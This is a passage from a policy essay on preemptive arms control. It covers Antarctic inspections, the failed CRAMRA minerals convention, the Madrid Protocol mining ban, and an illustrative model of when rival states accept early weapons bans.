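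The Chinese station, now called Qinling, opened in February 2024, so the Americans had inspected a building site. An Australian team visited the site in the same season as the Americans, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* (2020). Neither team could have examined equipment that China installed later.

The United States did not inspect again until January 2026, when it made unannounced visits to Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. In a statement quoted by the news site Polar Journal, the State Department said the inspection reflected its commitment to compliance with the treaty system, including the rules on military activities and mining. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that the consultative parties welcomed the American report that May. The parties have no agency that can enforce an inspector's findings,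 and because they decide by consensus, a criticized country can block a decision against it.

### What inspectors cannot judge

A satellite ground station uses an antenna and computers to exchange data with satellites. Antarctica is a good place for one because satellites in polar orbits pass close to the South Pole on every circuit. A dish that receives pictures of sea ice can also receive pictures of a naval base, and some equipment for tracking research satellites can track military ones.

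An inspector at a satellite ground station in Antarctica can photograph the antenna, note where it points and ask which satellites it serves, but none of this shows who uses the data after the station sends it home. If the data are encrypted, the inspector may not be able to tell what they show. Even readable data may not show whether the use is military, because a picture of sea ice can be useful to both a climate scientist and a navy. Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty opens all areas of Antarctica to inspection, including stations and their equipment, but the best evidence of military use would be in a ministry or headquarters thousands of miles away.

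The treaty does not specify how much military use would make such a station unlawful. Receiving images solely for a targeting staff would probably break the ban on military measures. It is much less clear what inspectors should say about a research station whose government shares some of the station's data with the armed forces.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is harder when outsiders struggle to tell military from civilian uses, because detecting violations then requires more intrusive monitoring. Inspectors in Antarctica already have complete physical access, but even that may not be enough to detect violations.

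Most recent suspicion concerns China. China Decoded, a journalist's newsletter, quotes Alexander Gray, a former White House official, as saying that the American government believes China is militarizing some Antarctic bases and has undeclared military personnel there. Gray offered no evidence, so his claim deserves little weight by itself. American inspectors have looked at allied facilities too. The US State Department's *Report of Inspections under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* (2006) covers China's Great Wall station and the German Antarctic Receiving Station, a satellite ground station on the Antarctic Peninsula.

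Better advance notice would help inspectors know what to look for, but compliance is poor. By 2023 only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022, although it later filed for the two most recent seasons. The Secretariat has indicated that almost no country reports its military personnel and equipment, even though the treaty requires it. Failing to declare soldiers at a Chinese station would therefore be a breach, but a common one, and would not show that the soldiers were doing anything military. At their May 2026 meeting, the consultative parties urged governments to "redouble efforts" to use the exchange system.

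### The rights in space and on the seabed

No government has used Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty to visit another country's facility on the Moon. Nobody has built a permanent base there, and no astronauts have landed since 1972. The Apollo 12 crew visited one of their own country's robotic landers, Surveyor 3, in November 1969 and brought parts of it home. In orbit, governments watch one another with their own radars, telescopes and satellites. American officials relied on intelligence rather than an inspection when they said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

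There is no public record of a party to the Seabed Treaty demanding consultations about a suspected violation, inspecting a suspicious object under Article III or taking a complaint to the Security Council. It is impossible to say whether anyone has used the simple right to observe, because warships and research vessels could already examine the deep seabed under the freedom of the high seas, without mentioning the treaty. Article III also requires a report only after the later stages of verification, so a navy that investigated an unidentified sonar contact and found a wreck would not have had to tell anyone.

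## Prohibition or regulation: the mining of Antarctica

The American inspectors who visited Antarctic stations in January 2026 were checking compliance with rules on both military activity and mining. The mining rules are more than thirty years newer because the Antarctic Treaty does not mention minerals. Governments took up the subject later, but before anyone had mined on the continent. In 1988 they agreed on a procedure for deciding whether to allow mining. Three years later they abandoned the procedure and agreed to ban mining.

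### Why the treaty left minerals out

The policy that Eisenhower approved in 1958 called for equal rules on any future economic development in Antarctica. The negotiators then dropped the joint administration that could have applied such rules. Without it, a minerals article would have been very hard to write, because someone has to license mines and collect royalties. Australia would presumably have insisted on doing both in the sector it claimed, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not recognize that claim. The freeze on claims let the parties work together despite this dispute, as long as they did not have to settle who owned the land. They did not have to in 1959, because no one had found a deposit worth mining.

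*The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (1989) for the US Congress, explains that by the 1970s geologists were learning more about Antarctica and mining there was becoming technically easier. The consultative parties feared that a major discovery made before they had agreed on rules would weaken the whole treaty system. A country that found oil in the sector it claimed would have had a strong reason to enforce its claim. Rules were easier to discuss while nobody knew where the deposits were, because no government could tell which rules would favor it. In 1981 the parties agreed to negotiate.

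### The minerals convention of 1988

The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988), usually called CRAMRA, took six years to negotiate and neither allowed mining in Antarctica outright nor banned it. A company sponsored by a government could prospect without prior approval. Prospecting meant looking for promising areas, for example by surveying from a ship, and could include drilling to a depth of 25 meters. The company needed permission to explore a particular deposit with deeper drilling, and further permission to extract the minerals.

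To get that far, its sponsor had to ask a Commission, on which all the consultative parties had seats, to open the area. The Commission could do so only by consensus, so a single objection would have kept the area closed. If nobody objected, the Commission would set up a Regulatory Committee for the area with ten basic members, four of them claimants and six non-claimants. The ten had to include every country that claimed the area, the United States, the Soviet Union and three developing countries.

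The committee would then draw up a "Management Scheme", in effect a contract with the company. Approval would require a two-thirds majority that included more than half of the claimants and more than half of the non-claimants. The company would receive an exploration permit and exclusive rights to the deposit. If its plans had not changed by the time it wanted to start mining, and no unforeseen environmental effects had been found, the committee would have to issue the development permit "without delay".

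Under CRAMRA, no mining activity could begin until the parties had judged that it would not cause significant harm to air, water, wildlife or climate, and that someone could respond effectively to an accident. The new institutions would decide what counted as "significant". Companies were strictly liable, so they would pay for environmental damage even if they had not been careless, unless an exceptional natural disaster, armed conflict or terrorism had caused it. A sponsoring government would owe part of the bill if better supervision would have prevented the damage and the company had not paid in full. The parties still had to negotiate a separate protocol on details such as limits on liability and a compensation fund, and no government could apply for an exploration permit until it was bound by that protocol.

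The Office of Technology Assessment called these hurdles demanding, but noted that companies knew they were better off with an agreement than without one. A company that found oil on land with no recognized owner could not be sure of keeping it. CRAMRA would have given the company a title that the other parties respected.

### How Australia and France blocked it

CRAMRA at first seemed likely to succeed. By 22 May 1989, 16 countries had signed it, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, according to the New Zealand foreign ministry's list of signatories (MFAT, *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*). That day, Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced that Australia would not sign. He said that his government opposed all mining in Antarctica and would instead seek a convention to protect the environment (Hawke 1989, *Transcript of Joint News Conference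 with Senator the Hon Gareth Evans QC*).

Australia could have signed, joined the Commission and vetoed every proposal to open an area. Evans, the foreign minister, explained that Australia would have had to announce this intention when it signed, and that a statement so contrary to the convention's basic purpose would not have been acceptable under international law. CRAMRA also prohibited reservations. Evans still thought the convention was better than no regime, and Graham Richardson, another minister, said he had favored signing it, although he called this "a pretty marginal decision". Both now saw a chance of something better. An oil tanker had run aground in Alaska that March, and Hawke thought the spill was changing opinion around the world.

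Senior French figures were already expressing similar views. The ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau was campaigning to make Antarctica a nature reserve. In June 1989 the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, said France and Australia would launch a joint diplomatic offensive, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Crusader claims Ice support*.

Either country could have stopped CRAMRA alone. The convention needed ratification by 16 of the 20 consultative parties that had adopted it, including every country needed to set up its institutions in all parts of Antarctica. Each claimant had a guaranteed seat on the committee for its own sector, so all seven had to join. This requirement resulted from a compromise that had brought the claimants into the negotiation. In *Ice convention ‘closes a gap’*, also in The Press, Malthus reported the surprise of Peter Wilkniss, who ran polar programs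 at the US National Science Foundation and thought CRAMRA filled a gap in the Antarctic Treaty.

Britain took a similar view. A minister told Parliament in July that the government still intended to ratify and would consider further environmental measures, "but not at the expense of the convention", according to Hansard (1989). Rejecting the convention was dangerous. The parties were observing a moratorium on mining only until they had a minerals convention, and a reporter asked Hawke what would happen if there was no convention and the moratorium failed. Hawke replied that every strategy had risks and that Australia had time to try persuasion. Australia could wait because nobody was about to start mining.

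### The American objection

Three more countries signed CRAMRA after Hawke's announcement, but none of the 19 signatories ever ratified it. In February 1990 New Zealand, which had hosted the final negotiations, set ratification aside, a decision that Hawke (1990) welcomed. In an April 1991 statement (PM Transcripts, 1991), Hawke credited France, Belgium and Italy with supporting the Australian initiative. He also credited Germany and Japan with joining them before a meeting in Madrid that month, where the main delegations reached a consensus.

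The parties planned to sign the new protocol in Madrid on 23 June 1991, the thirtieth anniversary of the Antarctic Treaty's entry into force, but the United States stopped them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica* reports that the other 25 consultative parties were ready to sign. A British minister told Parliament three days later that the Americans wanted more time to consider how governments could amend a ban on mining (Hansard, 1991). Green Left's *U.S. targets last wilderness*, a hostile account in an Australian left-wing newspaper, says that the draft would have let any one country prevent an end to the ban. The United States proposed letting any country leave the protocol on two years' notice.

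Curtis Bohlen, who led the American delegation, described the objection as a matter of principle. "We should not foreclose the right of future generations to make decisions," he told the New York Times, as quoted in the South African news report *Antarctica Day 2024* (Daily Maverick, 2024). A congressional committee later gave a more practical reason, that the United States might one day need Antarctic minerals.

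The compromise allowed countries to withdraw, but only after an attempt to change the ban had failed. On 3 July President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would sign, saying that the new text protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations" (Bush Presidential Library, 1991). The parties signed on 4 October. The protocol could not take effect until all 26 countries that were then consultative parties had ratified it. They finished doing so at the end of 1997, and it entered into force on 14 January 1998.

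### What Articles 7 and 25 say

Article 7 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (the Madrid Protocol) reads in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The ban covers prospecting, which CRAMRA would have allowed without a permit, as well as exploration and extraction. It has no end date, but Article 25 sets out how governments can change it.

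| | Amendment at any time | Amendment at a review conference | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is available | Now | After 14 January 2048, if any consultative party asks for a conference | If a conference adopts a change to the mining ban and the change has not taken effect three years later |
| Votes needed | All consultative parties | A majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 that were consultative parties in 1991 | None |
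| What must happen before it takes effect | All consultative parties ratify | Three-quarters of the consultative parties ratify, including all of the original 26 | Two years pass after the country gives notice |

Under Article 25, the ban continues unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force and includes an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and, if so, under what conditions. Any proposal at a review conference to change Article 7 must therefore come with such a regime. In practice, governments that wanted to lift the ban would first have to negotiate something like CRAMRA again.

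The mining ban does not expire in 2048, though many people believe it does. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* traces this "common misconception" to the review provisions. The ban stays in place if no government asks for a review conference that year, or if a conference meets and cannot agree. The program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* reports that the consultative parties noted the mistake at their 2016 meeting, where they adopted a resolution supporting the ban. At Helsinki in 2023, all of them again affirmed that the ban has no expiry date.

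The ban is still somewhat easier to escape after 2048 than before. A conference can adopt an amendment by majority, so Daily Maverick objects to the claim that only consensus could lift the ban. But the amendment cannot take effect until all of the original 26 countries have ratified it, so each of them keeps a veto. Only the three countries that became consultative parties later would lose theirs.

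The withdrawal clause that the United States demanded is the more important weakness. Suppose a government wants to drill for oil and requests a conference as soon as it can. It would need at least 20 of the 26 countries to support a new mining regime. If they adopted one in 2048 and a single country refused to ratify it, the government that wanted to drill could give notice in 2051 and leave in 2053. The veto would keep the ban in force but would not stop countries that wanted to end it from leaving. But a government acting alone could only call the conference, and most of the original 26 would have to turn against the ban before any country could leave.

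### Russian surveys and the exception for science

The exception for scientific research causes more immediate trouble. A geologist studying how Antarctica separated from other continents and a company looking for oil may use the same kind of ship to send sound waves into the seabed and record the echoes. CRAMRA distinguished them by their aim, defining prospecting as an attempt to identify areas with mineral potential, but an inspector cannot observe an aim. Openness is the better test, since the Antarctic Treaty requires advance notice of expeditions and calls for scientists to share their results freely, whereas a company would normally keep promising data to itself.

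Most of the argument concerns the Akademik Alexander Karpinsky, a survey ship that belongs to Rosgeo, Russia's state mineral exploration company. The ship has stopped at Cape Town on its way to and from Antarctica. According to Daily Maverick, its operators say they have mapped billions of tons of hydrocarbons there. Russia and South Africa say the surveys are scientific research. The Democratic Alliance, a party in South Africa's coalition government, calls them exploration aimed at future extraction and says they violate the protocol.

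The United States has imposed sanctions on the ship to constrain future Russian energy and mining projects. Daily Maverick takes this as an American admission that the voyages are not ordinary research. The sanctions suggest that Washington sees commercial value in the ship's work, but they are not a legal finding that Russia broke Article 7. As of December 2024, the Karpinsky was due to return to the Southern Ocean that season. *Сквозь лед и знамя*, an August 2026 article in the newspaper Izvestia (Севрюк and Петров, 2026), reported that Western sanctions had led Russia to make South Africa the new transport hub for its Antarctic expeditions, at greater cost and with longer journeys.

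The most recent consultative meeting took place in Hiroshima in May 2026. *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reports that the parties published the report of their closed discussions within a month, possibly faster than ever. Faster publication would help outsiders find out whether governments challenge surveys like Russia's, but Russia could still block any decision against it.

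### Why the ban was easier to agree

CRAMRA had 67 articles and an annex of 12 more, and its negotiators still left much of the liability question for later. They had to decide who could approve a mine, who would pay for an accident and what to do with any surplus revenue. Article 7 of the protocol bans mining, so none of these questions arises. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that under CRAMRA the claimants would have given up any prospect of exclusive rights to the minerals in their sectors. The ban spared them that concession, because it stops everyone else from mining there as well.

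The comparison makes the ban look a little better than it should. The protocol's negotiators could build on a decade of work, and some of their environmental standards closely follow CRAMRA's wording. They also postponed the hardest questions, which would return if governments ever tried to lift the ban.

Liability shows how hard those questions are. The protocol committed the parties to writing rules on liability, and in 2005 they adopted an annex that would make the organizers of expeditions and tourist voyages pay for environmental emergencies they cause. Japan's cabinet decided to accept the annex on 24 November 2026, but 日本時事新聞's *南極の事故費用、活動の主宰者に負担義務* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including the United States and China, must accept it before it takes effect. The mining ban entered into force a little over six years after it was signed, while the liability annex is still not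 in force 21 years after its adoption.

Regulation would also have made a later ban much harder to agree once mining began, because some companies and officials would have stood to lose from it. A company with an exploration permit would have had exclusive rights to protect. Its sponsoring government, if not already on the Commission, would have gained a seat for as long as the contract lasted. The committee could have canceled the contract without that government's consent only on specified grounds, such as unacceptable environmental damage or a breach of the rules.

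Fishing offers a comparison, since many of the same governments belong to CCAMLR, the commission that manages marine life in the Southern Ocean. In 2026 it failed for the tenth year in a row to create a new marine protected area, according to *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026). The latest proposal covered waters off the western Antarctic Peninsula, where fleets already catch krill, so restrictions there could cost them income.

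States may have given up little by banning mining, since it would have lost money anyway. Richardson said in 1989 that the chances of mining depended largely on what people found and on advances in technology, and the chances of keeping a ban depended on the same things. Nobody mined Antarctica before the ban took effect in 1998 either, so the protocol explains little of the absence of mines. But the United States would not give up the option to mine without a way to recover it, which suggests that officials thought it might be worth something later.

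Under CRAMRA, a company could have profited from finding a deposit, but the protocol bars companies from extracting what they find. Private firms therefore have little reason to pay for exploration, and without it nobody is likely to learn whether an Antarctic mine could be profitable.

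## The cost of giving up an unused option

By 1998 governments had given up Antarctic minerals, orbital bombs and seabed launchers without having used any of them. Foreclosure means giving up an option in advance, along with whatever it may later be worth. It can be cheap while nobody depends on the option, which is the main reason to expect early bans to be easier than disarmament. For weapons, the argument has five premises, which serve as conditions for an early ban:

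- No constituency yet defends the weapon.
- Other weapons already do its job.
- Neither side expects a clear lead.
- The line between what is banned and what is permitted is easy to draw.
- Each side could see violations at a tolerable cost.

### Evidence for the five conditions

A weapon's constituency is the services, firms, laboratories and officials who would lose budgets or missions if it were banned. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that banning a weapon may be easier before armed forces have added it to their arsenals and come to rely on it for defense. The American debate about the seabed in 1969 fits this suggestion, because the Joint Chiefs were defending only a possible future need.

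Military use of space had more defenders. In *The Province of All Mankind*, which includes his chapters on the treaty, Buono describes the Air Force's ambitions in space as substantial and thinks it took a long series of small agreements to overcome them. But the Air Force wanted a general military role in space, and the treaty ruled out only one part of it, for which the United States had no program.

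In July 1963, American intelligence agencies estimated that keeping 10 to 25 weapons in orbit for five years would cost more than five times as much as deploying the same number of large, protected missiles on the ground (U.S. State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63, July 15*, 1963). They also expected the orbital weapons to be less accurate, less reliable and slower to respond. Eisenhower's science advisers had reached a similar view in their 1958 primer on space, which called satellite bombers "clumsy and ineffective ways of doing a job" (quoted by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences).

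Missiles could not do everything an orbital bomb could, however. The agencies warned in their intelligence estimate that a bomb passing overhead might frighten people as a "sword of Damocles", although a few such bombs would have negligible military value. They thought the Soviet Union might launch one for prestige and put the near-term chance at less than even, which could still be a considerable risk.

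The same estimate suggests that neither superpower could count on a lasting lead. The Soviet Union could put one or a few nuclear weapons into orbit at any time, but the agencies thought Moscow would take into account that the United States would demonstrate a comparable capability as fast as it could. This is an American view of Soviet thinking, so it is better evidence of American confidence than of Soviet expectations.

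The seabed ban's central rule was clear before its limits were agreed. In a 1968 memorandum enclosed with *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)*, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford told President Johnson that the Pentagon disagreed with the other agencies on four issues, including what the treaty would permit. But they all agreed that the proposal was meant to ban permanently fixed weapons of mass destruction. Wording attached to *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach)* would forbid each party to "emplace or fix" such weapons on the seabed beyond a narrow coastal band. Negotiators later argued about crawling launchers and the width of the band, but hardly about nuclear missiles bolted to the ocean floor.

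The intelligence agencies expected to detect tests of an orbital bombardment system without inspections, at least a year or two before the system became accurate and reliable. They could not promise to identify a single bomb in orbit, because the Soviet Union did not have to reveal what a satellite carried until the bomb exploded.

The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2022) summarizes six traits that the law professor Sean Watts thinks affect whether a weapon can be regulated, including effectiveness, novelty and deployment. Effective weapons that give unprecedented access to enemy targets have tended to escape regulation, while the record for novel weapons is mixed. Novelty alone is evidently not enough to get a weapon regulated, and neither is demand for a ban. Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler observed in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle*, a German article on preventive arms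 control, that digital and automated warfare had increased the demand for such agreements but had not produced any.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two rivals, A and B, are each considering whether to develop the same weapon. It would be worth 20 to its owner and would harm the other side by 30, counting fear and the expense of countermeasures. Under a ban, each side would spend 0.5 on checking the other.

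Suppose each side has a 10 percent chance of making the weapon work. By accepting a ban, each forgoes 10 percent of 20, which is 2. It avoids 10 percent of 30, which is 3. After paying 0.5 for checking, each is better off by 0.5. In general, a side's gain from a ban is:

30 × (rival's chance of success) − 20 × (own chance of success) − 0.5

| A's chance | B's chance | A's gain from a ban | B's gain from a ban | Result |
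|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both accept |
| 90% | 30% | −9.5 | 20.5 | A refuses |
| 90% | 90% | 8.5 | 8.5 | Both accept |
| 1% | 1% | −0.4 | −0.4 | Neither bothers |
| 10%, with a 20% chance of undetected cheating | 10%, with the same chance of cheating | −0.1 | −0.1 | Both refuse |

In this model, a large enough lead blocks a ban, but the two sides can still agree late in development if both are close to success. When both are almost certain to succeed, each has more to fear than at the start, and a ban is worth 8.5 to each. When only A is close to success, a ban would require it to give up a probable advantage to avoid a fairly small danger. The two sides do not have to be exactly equal. If B's chance of success is 30 percent, A would still accept a ban as long as its own chance is below 42.5 percent.

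B could also offer A a concession on another subject in return for a ban. B would gain 20.5 from the ban and A would lose 9.5, so a concession worth 15 would leave each side 5.5 better off. Such deals are hard to arrange when the value of what each side gives up is a matter of opinion. In 1962 the Soviet Union demanded the removal of American bases abroad in return for a ban on orbital weapons, which was far more than Washington would accept.

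The 1 percent case shows that a ban can come too early. Checking costs the same however unlikely the weapon is, so when both sides have the same chance, a ban is worth having only if that chance exceeds 5 percent. A ban also takes ministers' time, which they seldom spend on a weapon they think will never exist.

In the last row, each side keeps its own promise but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other will pursue the weapon undetected. The ban then removes only 80 percent of the danger, so each side avoids 2.4 instead of 3 and ends up losing 0.1. A weapon that was more likely to work could justify accepting a higher risk of cheating, but if the chance of undetected cheating reached one third, no ban between equals would be worth accepting, however likely the weapon was to work.

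The result also depends on the weapon hurting the rival more than it helps the owner. If the rival lost only 20, a ban between equals would spare each side a loss equal to the gain it gave up, and both would still have to pay for checking. A rival can lose more than the owner gains when it feels forced to respond. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes this reasoning behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. If one superpower built them, the other would add offensive missiles to restore its deterrent, leaving both worse off.

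The model leaves out constituencies, the people with a stake in keeping a weapon, and they are the main reason lateness matters in practice. Suppose that by the time both sides reach 90 percent, jobs and budgets have raised the value each government places on its own weapon from 20 to 30. Each would then give up 27 to avoid 27, and checking would leave each with a net loss of 0.5. Governments sometimes ban weapons they have used for decades, as many did with land mines, but they must overcome these constituencies to do so.

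A state can also demand concessions for removing a weapon it has already fielded. In the 1963 intelligence estimate, the agencies expected that if the Soviet Union put a bomb in orbit and the UN asked for its removal, Moscow would demand something in return, perhaps an end to American observation satellites. The United States might then have had to make a concession to get rid of a weapon with almost no military value, whereas an agreement made beforehand required only a similar promise from each side.

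### Option value

The Joint Chiefs had a reasonable argument for keeping the option to build weapons they did not yet want. A government that can wait for more information is free to build a weapon if it proves worthwhile and drop the idea if it does not. The value of keeping that choice open is called option value, and it grows with uncertainty.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a weapon costs 20 to build and will turn out to be worth either 10 or 30, with equal odds. Its average value equals its cost, so a government that builds it immediately gains nothing on average. A government that waits to learn the value will build it only if it is worth 30, and so will gain 10 half the time. The option to wait is therefore worth 5. If the possible values are instead 0 and 40, the average is unchanged but the option is worth 10.

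Military planners in the 1960s had reason to worry that an option with no current use might become valuable later. The intelligence agencies that dismissed orbital bombs in 1963 also called it "extremely hazardous" to predict Soviet decisions many years ahead, because rapid progress might make new kinds of weapons feasible. Dulles's 1958 comparison of Antarctica with Alaska rested on the same idea, although he and the Joint Chiefs drew opposite conclusions from it. Lamberth and Scharre find that governments uncertain about an emerging technology may prefer to keep the option of using it.

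But the rival also has an option, and a ban removes both. If the rival would build its weapon half the time and cause 30 in damage each time, a ban would spare the other side an expected loss of 15, which is more than its own option is worth in either version of the example. Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for keeping one's own option, but it also makes the rival's option more worrying. The Chiefs' argument is strongest for a government that expects to use new technology better than its rival, which is again the case of unequal chances.

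A treaty can also preserve part of the option by allowing research and withdrawal. The intelligence agencies thought a reliable orbital weapon would need at least a year of testing after its first launch, so the year's notice the Outer Space Treaty requires for withdrawal might not have delayed a country much, though it would have warned the country's rival.

The promise would be worthless if it were too easy to leave. When the American principals discussed their exit language in October 1963, one draft mentioned "technological advance". According to the State Department memorandum, Rusk objected that this seemed to mean the United States would put up a system as soon as it had developed one. Fisher explained that the phrase had more to do with a possible need for additional assurance later. Rusk preferred "extraordinary events", which kept a way out without suggesting that the United States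 planned to use it.

### The veil of uncertainty

Agreement can also be easier when governments do not know which of them will benefit from a weapon. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people behind a "veil of uncertainty", who cannot tell how a rule will affect them, have a selfish reason to choose one that treats every position fairly. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements in 1989. This veil is real ignorance about the future, whereas John Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people do not know who they are.

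In the worked example, suppose both governments know that one of them will eventually have a 90 percent chance and the other 30 percent, but neither knows which. Each is equally likely to lose 9.5 or gain 20.5 from a ban, so on average a ban is worth 5.5 to each. Both should sign before anyone knows who is ahead, because after that the leader will refuse.

When states negotiated over Antarctic minerals in the 1980s, nobody knew whose sector held the valuable deposits. Governments had a better idea of who would benefit from a weapons ban. American officials knew in 1962 that Soviet rockets could lift heavier payloads than American ones, and in 1969 the Joint Chiefs thought geography would make a seabed ban favor the Soviet Union. Officials were less certain about what either side could eventually do with the technology. In 1963 US intelligence agencies could not say with confidence what sort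 of orbital system the Soviet Union might develop, or whether it would seriously try.

A good counterargument comes from another political scientist, James Fearon, who pointed out in 1998 that governments have more reason to hold out for favorable terms when they expect an agreement to last, since they will live with the terms for longer. Uncertainty about the future does not remove this incentive. A simple ban reduces the problem by leaving less to divide, but the superpowers still bargained for months over whether the seabed treaty should apply from 3 or 12 miles off the coast.

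### The Collingridge dilemma

A serious drawback of negotiating early is that governments may not know what to ban. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is still easy to control, people do not know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, in his words, "control has become costly and slow".

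Early weapons rules sometimes missed a dangerous use or banned a weapon that later proved to have a humane one. Before the First World War, as Lamberth and Scharre recount, governments outlawed poison gas only when projectiles released it. In its first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, Germany released the gas from canisters, which the wording technically allowed. The 1899 ban covered expanding bullets, which police forces now use widely, partly because they are less likely to pass through a target and hit a bystander.

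The first space lawyers disagreed about whether to make rules before there was anything in space to regulate. Seven months before the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, the US Navy's top lawyer, Chester Ward, compared early space law to writing a highway code without knowing what modern cars could do (quoted in Buono, *The Province of All Mankind*). Other lawyers wanted rules early because governments had failed to bring the atomic bomb under international control in the 1940s, before an arms race began. Ward's caution made sense for detailed traffic rules, but a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit required much less knowledge, because governments already understood what the warheads could do.

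Drafters can reduce the risk that a ban becomes obsolete by basing it on something more stable than a weapon's design. The Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties mainly restrict where weapons may be placed, so improvements in missile guidance do not make them obsolete. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers defines the banned weapons by their purpose rather than by a limit on laser power, which engineers could have evaded or overtaken. Such definitions can still miss the most useful weapons. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, does not prohibit most anti-satellite weapons.

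Governments can also wait a little before banning a weapon. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog that does not represent the organization's policy, recommends acting in a "viability window", which opens when a usable weapon seems imminent and closes when armed forces begin to use it. For almost a decade, governments rejected proposals to ban blinding lasers as science fiction. They became more interested in the early to mid-1990s, when the technology had advanced far enough for companies to consider selling such weapons.

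The laser case resembles the move from a 1 percent to a 10 percent chance in the worked example. It supports waiting until a threat is believable, but it is a favorable case, because blindness is an unusually disturbing injury and armed forces had other ways to disable an enemy. For a more valuable weapon, news that one country was about to succeed might also reveal who was ahead, lifting the veil of uncertainty just as governments were becoming willing to negotiate.

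### Cheap promises and precedents

The worked example also shows how a promise that required little sacrifice when it was made may later fail, which was the danger behind Quarles's objection in 1958. Suppose both governments sign while their chances are equal, and A then pulls ahead to 90 percent while B reaches 30. A would now gain 9.5 by leaving, so the ban survives only if leaving would also bring A losses greater than that.

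Other countries' reactions may be part of that cost. According to the 1963 intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union would have to consider resentment abroad, a probable UN resolution against it and an ambitious American military space program. None of these reactions depended on a treaty, since there wasn't one yet. But a treaty makes it harder for a government to claim that it has done nothing wrong, and so may make such reactions stronger.

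The fear that a rival will respond in kind seems to matter more to compliance than how much a country gave up by signing. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, although democratic institutions could keep a country complying for longer. Morrow studied wartime conduct, so his results apply only loosely to peacetime bans on deployment, but they suggest that Quarles should have worried less about when governments signed than about whether they could detect a violation and respond to it. An early ban may also reduce the temptation to violate it, because no military service has built careers and budgets around the weapon.

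Admiral Burke feared that others would use the Antarctic plan as a precedent, and bans do tend to spread. Buono notes that the Polish plan for a nuclear-free central Europe, which NATO rejected, became a model for treaties that now cover Latin America, Africa, Central Asia, Southeast Asia and the South Pacific. Lamberth and Scharre think that the ban on land mines probably made the ban on cluster munitions possible.

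A precedent does not bind a government to accept the next proposal. The United States used the Antarctic Treaty as a model for space but refused to demilitarize the seabed. Negotiators could copy language from earlier treaties, and governments found refusals more awkward to explain, but these precedents did not make the United States give up weapons or equipment it already relied on.

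## Real restraint or codified disinterest

Critics of the three treaties doubt that the United States and the Soviet Union gave up anything. They see the treaties as codified disinterest, bans only on what the parties had already decided not to build. Nobody has found evidence that any government stationed a nuclear weapon in Antarctica, in orbit or on the deep seabed during the Cold War, but disinterest would explain that as well as restraint would.

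The evidence of restraint would be better if a government had been paying for a program and not just for studies, if a military service, laboratory or minister had wanted the weapon, and if records showed that officials canceled or redesigned it because of the treaty or the negotiations. A treaty can fail this strict test and still have done some good, because a ban may also discourage people from proposing a weapon in the first place, which leaves little for historians to find.

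### Antarctica

Military bases in Antarctica clearly fail the test. When Eisenhower raised the danger of a Soviet base in March 1958, Admiral Burke doubted that bases there were feasible. Burke was the plan's leading opponent, so he had good reason to mention an American base if the Navy wanted one.

Nuclear explosions are a closer case. Moore writes that American officials hoped to reserve the right to conduct nuclear tests, and the treaty took that right away. But there is little sign that any weapons laboratory planned to test in Antarctica. In August and September 1958, while diplomats were preparing the Antarctic conference, the US Navy launched three nuclear weapons from a ship and exploded them high over the South Atlantic, north of the future treaty area. After the 1963 test-ban treaty outlawed explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, the Antarctic ban mattered mainly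 for underground tests, which the United States could conduct far more easily in Nevada.

The treaty may have restrained the rival claimants more than the superpowers, since their dispute had already led to gunfire before 1959. In 1982 Argentina and Britain went to war over the Falkland Islands. That June, British forces retook South Thule, an island just north of 60° South where Argentina had kept a station, but neither country attacked the other's stations inside the treaty area. The freeze on claims left them little to gain by fighting there. Both also had more urgent uses for their forces, so the treaty may not fully explain their restraint.

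### Nuclear explosions in space

The 1963 test ban is a useful example of an agreement that stopped something governments were actually doing. It was not preemptive, because both superpowers had already exploded nuclear weapons in space.

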